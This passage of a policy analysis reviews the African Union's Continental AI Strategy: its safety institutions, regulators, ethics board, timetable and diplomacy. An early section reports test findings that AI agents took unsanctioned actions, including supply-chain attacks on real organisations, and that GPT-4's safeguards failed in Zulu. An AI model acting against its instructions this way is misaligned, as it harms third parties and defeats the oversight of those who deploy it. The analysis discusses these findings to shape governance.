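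So the Strategy covers this case, though it leaves the timing to each government. That timing is difficult because capable models soon become available to anyone. AISI found that recent models with downloadable weights performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. No company can cut off a person who runs such a model on their own computer. AISI cautions that the finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability, and that its simulated networks lack the active defenders of a well-protected real network. Few utilities could replace their control systems in seven months, so waiting for certainty would be unwise.

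An imported AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, could act against its instructions. For example, a port authority might license a foreign agent to maintain customs software and tell it to work only on the authority's own code. To finish a task, the agent might still insert malicious code into a supplier's software, which other ports also use.

Something very similar has happened in testing. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through software or suppliers it relies on). In separate simulations, it found that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. These were cyber tests, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent doing routine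 office work would behave this way.

No clause in the Strategy deals directly with the port's problem. The port authorised the agent, so the ban on unauthorised access to AI systems doesn't apply. The supplier could call the intrusion a cyberattack, but the Commission assumes a human attacker in its list, and nobody intended an attack here. The Commission does propose standards for public procurement and public registers of the AI systems in use and any incidents they cause. A register would record the incident afterwards, and procurement standards could help prevent it if a government wrote limits on agents into them.

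### Present harms and imported failures

Many people who work on AI in Africa would say that the third case is the wrong place to start. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) reports that one ambassador at a February 2026 roundtable on safe AI warned against systems that create dependency and extract African data while the value goes elsewhere. The University of Cape Town's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* lists election deepfakes, surveillance, online violence against women, unreliable models trained on Western data, and job losses in outsourcing.

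Several of these harms are happening now, so governments can count victims and test remedies. Exclusion also makes the harms worse, because developers who never consult African users are unlikely to notice how their products fail in Africa. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) reports a discussion that ended with a call for Africans to build their own institutions rather than wait for solutions imposed from the Global North.

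Wiaterek and colleagues also want African institutions, but disagree about what those institutions should study. They expect advanced AI to harm Africa more because threats do the most damage where people are least prepared. Competition may lead the countries that build the models to neglect safeguards, and states that import the models would be exposed to the resulting failures. They think advanced AI could cause large-scale devastation, or even human extinction, long before its promised benefits arrive. That is the most speculative part of their case, and their argument for local expertise doesn't depend on it.

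One of their examples supports both positions. They cite evidence that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave advice on committing terrorism when users wrote in Zulu. This is both a failure of a frontier model's safeguards and an example of exclusion, since the safeguards were weaker in an African language. A Zulu-speaking test team would have been useful for studying either problem.

The disagreement matters most when a ministry has only a handful of specialists. Fraud, biased tools and election deepfakes probably deserve most of their time. African governments can't retrain a foreign company's model, so for now they can address loss of control mainly through purchase contracts. They can restrict what an agent may access, keep the means to shut it off and require the supplier to report incidents. These terms would take only a few pages, and the Strategy would be stronger if the Commission had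 included them.

### The conference, the centre and the expert group

The Commission made three promises specifically on safety: an annual conference on AI safety and security, a centre of excellence on the same subject, and an expert group on AI's impact on peace and security. As of early December 2026, only the expert group clearly exists.

There is no public trace of the conference. A white paper discussed at the Research ICT Africa event in September 2025 recommended that the AU introduce an annual forum on AI safety and security, which suggests that nobody there knew of an existing one. The closest substitute is an annual "AI for Africa Conference". According to Amani Africa, heads of state decided in February 2026 to establish it, after a first meeting in Cape Town the previous September. That decision came out of a briefing on the G20 summit, and the title suggests a conference on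 AI in general.

There is no sign of the centre of excellence either, although the Commission's timetable called for such centres to be designated in 2025–26. In April 2026, the African Union Peace and Security Council directed the Commission to "explore" an African centre of excellence on AI for research, policy coordination and training. If created, it would be a general AI centre with a role in peace and security, and it might never study safety in the sense of section 2.4.4.2.

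The expert group began outside the Strategy. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)* (2024) records that the Council requested the group on 13 June 2024, the day the ICT ministers endorsed the Strategy. Abou-Zeid also gave a presentation at the Council's meeting. The resulting Advisory Group on AI first met on 6 March 2025, and Amani Africa treats it as the same body that the Strategy proposed.

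The African Union's advisory group on AI has nine members, according to TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*. Its chair is Samson Itodo, who directs the civic organisation Yiaga Africa. According to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*, the group has a four-year term and must report every six months. Its remit includes elections, cybersecurity, disinformation and the ethical use of AI in military operations.

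In June 2024 the AU's Peace and Security Council (PSC) asked the Commission for a comprehensive study "as soon as possible" and for a common African position on AI, peace and security, with the UN's September summit in mind. In April 2026 the PSC noted progress on a shorter policy brief but was still asking the Commission to speed up the study and the common position. Neither appears to have been published since.

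Amani Africa reports that in March 2025 the PSC also called for an African charter on AI, a centre to monitor AI developments and a forum on AI for peace and security. Dersso and Habu warn that so many initiatives in different parts of the AU could fragment its policy.

The subject at least remains on the agenda. *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the AU wants countries to cover AI-driven threats in their plans on women, peace and security. On 5 November 2026, the PSC and its European Union counterpart opened a retreat in Addis Ababa with AI governance as one of four priorities, according to allAfrica (2026). A finished common position would have given the African side an agreed text to bring to those talks.

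## How the Strategy would govern AI, and what has been built

Under the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, national governments would make and enforce the rules on AI. The AU would advise them, draft model laws and review the largest systems. The AU Commission would coordinate African positions in global negotiations.

### National rules and regulators

The Commission wants each government to start with its existing laws. It lists nine kinds, including data protection, consumer protection, competition and whistleblowing laws. Each government would amend these where necessary, identify gaps, and write a national AI strategy after open public consultation. Each government would also assess how AI systems affect people, for instance with UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, and support African-led research on new risks.

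A ride-hailing company might use software that cuts off drivers with poor ratings. *The African Union’s Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis by Akana and King’ori for the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, says that some African data protection laws restrict automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where such a law applies, a driver could perhaps already challenge the decision. Labour law may not protect a driver who is not legally an employee, and the Commission names protection for gig workers as a likely gap. An impact assessment that consulted drivers might have caught the problem before launch. The Commission also proposes independent institutions to oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and provide redress, which would give drivers somewhere to complain if the assessment missed the problem.

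Those institutions would need inspectors who understand the software, the power to demand a company's records, and some independence from the ministry that promotes AI. The Commission offers to help states set them up but doesn't specify their powers.

The Strategy also recommends two cheaper tools. One is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets a company test a product on a limited number of people for a limited time, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. For example, a health regulator could let a start-up try its X-ray software in three clinics for six months while a doctor checks every result, and then decide what rules the software needs before hospitals buy it.

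A transparency register is a public list of the AI systems in use. The Commission's version would show whom each system may affect, what incidents it has caused and how to complain. The ride-hailing driver could use it to find out that software made the decision. The register's usefulness would depend on the reports that go into it, but the Commission doesn't say who must file them.

### Model laws and an advisory board

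At the continental level, the Commission proposes model AI laws that governments could adapt, ethics guidelines suited to Africa, and an advisory board. The board would study ways of governing AI, train policymakers and give governments technical help. The model laws and technical help could save a small country much work, since a ministry with only a few lawyers is unlikely to draft a good AI law from scratch.

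It is uncertain how African the models would be. The AU consistently rejects imported ethics and regulatory "mimicry" in its policy documents, according to the Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge. Yet the Commission wants drafters of African rules to consider "emerging best practices" abroad, citing the EU's AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act and British AI regulation. Canada's was only a bill, and it died when parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Drafters could borrow from abroad without mimicry, but they would have to know which foreign rules had worked, and in mid-2024 hardly any had been in force long enough to tell.

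### The ethics board and a foreign model

The Commission's boldest proposal is an independent regional AI Ethics Board. It would review applications from research groups to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies.

Suppose a company in California is about to train a large language model that an African mobile operator has agreed to offer to 40 million subscribers in eight countries. The company's lawyers read the Strategy to find out whether the company needs the board's approval.

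They would first have to decide whether the company is an "AI research group". It might be, but they could argue that the phrase means universities and laboratories, or only groups based in Africa. The review also applies to developing a system, so the operator that distributes the model would apparently not have to apply. A company that had finished its model before the board existed would probably not have to apply either.

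The Strategy does not define "large-scale" either. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If the board borrowed that figure, a huge model with few African users would need approval, while a small one on 40 million African phones would not. The expected number of African users would be a better measure because the board's purpose is to protect African societies, although a company could understate that number.

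Even if the lawyers concluded that the company should apply, no law would compel it to. The Strategy doesn't bind governments, let alone a company in California. A government could require the board's approval before a company sells AI services in its country. Kenya is debating an Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, and one of the most contested questions is whether to classify systems centrally by risk, as the EU does, or to take a more flexible approach, according to Vellum's *The AI Scramble*. Either kind of law could in principle require an outside review. A Kenyan regulator could enforce that requirement more easily against a mobile operator with a Kenyan licence than against the developer.

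Finally, the text sets no criteria, no deadline for a decision, no appeals procedure and no consequence for a refusal. A company that was refused could still offer the model over the internet, although the operator might withdraw to stay on good terms with the governments that license it. If the company published the model's weights, anyone with a suitable computer could run it whatever the operator did.

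The proposed AI board resembles the research ethics committees that review medical trials. Such a committee can stop a trial because hospitals, funders and journals refuse to work with researchers who lack its approval. The AI board would need similar partners, and governments are the obvious candidates because they buy software. The Commission already wants standards for public procurement of AI, but it doesn't connect them to the board. If governments agreed to buy only systems that the board had reviewed, companies would have a reason to apply for review even without a new treaty.

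An advisory board could be useful even without the power to block anything. Few African ministries can evaluate a large model themselves, and a published opinion would give all 55 governments an assessment they could use. But the model's developer would have to let the board test it, and the board would have little to offer in return.

### The timetable at the end of 2026

The Commission planned to prepare for the Strategy in 2024 and carry it out between 2025 and 2030. The first phase, in 2025–2026, was for governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and training. A review was to follow in 2027, and the second phase, with the core projects, was to begin in 2028. The Commission also promised a five-year implementation plan that would account for differences between member states.

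| Promise | Due | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | No date | No published text found |
| Advisory board on AI | 2025–2026 | No clear sign of it |
| AI Ethics Board | No date | No clear sign of it |
| African AI readiness index | No date | Still described as planned in May 2026 |
| Midterm review | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Core projects | From 2028 | Not yet due |

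The implementation plan may exist inside the AU. The Ethiopian News Agency's *African Union Champions AI for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation* reports that the AU is supporting member states "through its five-year implementation plan". A government needs the text to know what help it can expect, and when. AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, has a separate *AI Roadmap for Africa* for the same years, but the Strategy assigns the implementation plan to the Commission.

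The advisory board is separate from the Peace and Security Council's Advisory Group on AI. That group could take on some of the board's work, but helping a ministry write a procurement standard would be a different job. The AU has also named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, its Champion for AI and Digital Health. In that role, he can press other heads of government to act, but he can't review AI models or hear complaints. Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* questions whether the AU has the institutions to turn that leadership into binding and lasting policy.

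The Commission meant to use the readiness index to track progress, and the 2027 review is supposed to refine its indicators, but the index is still missing. The African Union entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, updated in May 2026, still lists both the index and the review as planned. This is only modest evidence that the index hasn't appeared, because such entries often repeat the original document. If the index doesn't appear soon, the reviewers will have no common baseline from 2025 to compare with.

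The index would measure each state's progress in the priority areas of its own national strategy. A government with modest aims could therefore score better than a more ambitious one, and the index would have nothing to measure for a government without a strategy.

### Counting national strategies

In July 2024 the Commission counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies: Mauritius (2018), Algeria and Egypt (2021), and Benin, Rwanda and Senegal (2023). It named ten others that had taken significant steps towards AI policies and institutions. Of those ten, Kenya has since launched a strategy, in March 2025, and Akana and King’ori include Nigeria among the countries that have released one.

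That makes at least eight. The true figure is probably higher, because the other eight governments on the Commission's list have had more than two years to finish, but the AU doesn't appear to have published a newer count. The total also depends on which documents are counted, since Rwanda's is formally a policy, Algeria's is a strategy for research and innovation, and Nigeria published a draft before its final text.

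Experts met in Libreville, Gabon, from 28 to 30 September 2026 with support from the UN Development Programme. They identified 22 challenges and made 36 recommendations, according to *Stratégie IA* (christinabenneth, 2026), an article on the news site Gabonactu. They recommended human supervision of sensitive applications, stronger regulation and better data sharing. They also named obstacles in the civil service, including resistance to change and a lack of equipment. The results were explicitly not yet a national strategy.

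Two months later, officials and development partners had reviewed a draft for 2026–2030, according to *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026). Until the text is final, Gabon belongs in the count only if drafts are included. The government has moved quickly, but the first year of the plan will be nearly over before it takes effect. A meeting of experts also isn't the open public consultation that the Commission asks for.

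The growing number of strategies is weak evidence of the AU's influence. All six on the original list came before the continental text. Akana and King'ori find that many national strategies already shared its principles, such as respect for human rights and the use of diverse data, so governments must have had other sources. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is a likely one. Pollicy (2025), a civic technology organisation in Uganda, points to the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules become standards elsewhere. The most visible outside help in Gabon came from the UN.

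Regional blocs may also adopt AI strategies. The East African Community has put a draft before its ministers, according to *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026). Neighbours with a common market have a practical reason to agree on rules, since a lender or ride-hailing company often operates in several of them. But they could also end up with national, regional and continental texts that use different definitions.

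### Data protection and the missing machinery

Akana and King'ori expect data protection law to play a key part in regulating AI in Africa, mainly because many countries already have such laws and authorities to enforce them, whereas few have any law on AI. Data protection authorities in Senegal and Morocco have already acted against the use of facial recognition.

This is convincing mainly for systems that process information about identifiable people. A farming app could recommend the wrong pesticide to 10,000 growers even if its developer handled every grower's data correctly. The Commission itself calls for separate legal protection against algorithmic bias, and Akana and King’ori acknowledge that regulators have taken few actions specific to AI.

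They also warn of fragmented rules. Only 15 of the 55 AU members had ratified the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection when it entered into force. The Californian company in the example above could face different privacy procedures in each of its eight markets. A large company can pay lawyers, but a start-up in Dakar may stay in Senegal, so the lack of common rules could hurt African developers most.

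*Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024), published by the Global Center on AI Governance, praises the Strategy as timely and rights-driven but identifies international partnerships and data governance as critical gaps. The Center's chief executive, Rachel Adams, and its researcher Ayantola Alayande helped with the Strategy's drafting and consultation. People seldom point out gaps in work they helped produce, so the paper's criticism is more informative than its praise.

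The Strategy has a section on partnerships with other regions and proposes a regional instrument for sharing data across borders. But it does not set terms, such as which data a government should refuse to give a foreign partner.

Regulators, judges, members of parliament, campaigners and others spent five days testing the Strategy in a role-play at the African School on Internet Governance, held in Accra from 27 October to 1 November 2026. One participant judged it more harshly in APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026*, finding strong commitments to rights and inclusion but few mechanisms to make them "binding, funded or enforceable". The participant also concedes that a strategy is not a law and can't be tested as one. That is fair, but a non-binding text can still specify who should file a register entry or what counts as a large model.

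### Africa in global AI governance

The Commission wants to lead Africa's participation in global AI debates through a high-level coordination mechanism, in which member states, regional blocs and AU bodies would agree on common positions before major meetings. It would also train diplomats, run a portal listing relevant events and encourage African states to host some of them.

These proposals address specific complaints. Most meetings take place in rich countries, where travel is expensive, and African officials often don't hear about them in time. Some technical discussions require expertise their governments lack. African experts do attend, but the Commission sees this partly as brain drain.

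The Commission names twelve forums where governments discuss AI, including the UN, the G7, the G20 and the OECD. The list includes ASEAN and the Inter-American Development Bank, which have no African members, but omits the AI safety summits. Two of these summits took place before the Executive Council adopted the Strategy, one at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and the other in Seoul in May 2024.

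Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended both summits and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. The Strategy takes its list of safety threats from a British paper published for the Bletchley summit, so its drafters must have known something about the process. Omitting the summits may have been an oversight, since the list of forums only gives examples, but they are still missing from the text that was supposed to tell the Commission where to coordinate. The Commission itself took part in the Paris summit of February 2025 and signed the final statement.

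Fewer African countries belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and compare methods. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, Kenya was its only African member. Membership gives Kenya direct access to discussions about testing the models that the whole continent imports. The Commission's coordination mechanism would be a natural way to share what Kenya learns.

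The UN offers broader access. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, brought member states together with companies, researchers and civil society (Spiniello 2026, *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*). African states did not need an invitation from a smaller club, although Geneva is the kind of expensive city the Commission complains about. In its written input, the Global Center on AI Governance asked for red lines grounded in human rights, ideally in a global convention, and for a fund for computing power in the Global South. Both requests are more specific than any goal the Strategy sets for African diplomats.

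Spiniello asks whether taking part gives the AU any influence. She starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's account of three "digital empires": the United States, whose companies run the platforms; China, which finances and builds infrastructure; and the EU, which regulates. Spiniello accepts that these material ties carry rules across borders, but she objects that the account makes everyone else look like a recipient and so hides priorities that originate elsewhere. She treats the Strategy as part of a wider African framework that includes the Malabo Convention and the AU's data policy, and through which states can coordinate before negotiations reach their final stages. She thinks the useful question is how the AU can shape norms while others control the infrastructure, the agenda and the concepts.

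Pollicy found that the EU remains the main standard setter for digital rules. The EU has this power because a company that breaks its rules can lose access to a rich market. The AU has a potential market of 1.3 billion people but no common AI law, so a company can ignore the Strategy without risking its access to that market.

Spiniello's argument still holds in a narrower form despite this objection. Early coordination can influence a UN text even if the AU can't punish anyone for ignoring it, because 55 votes matter in a body where each state has one. But coordination can't make a developer submit its model for review. To require that, enough African governments would have to use their existing powers over licences, public contracts and personal data on similar terms.
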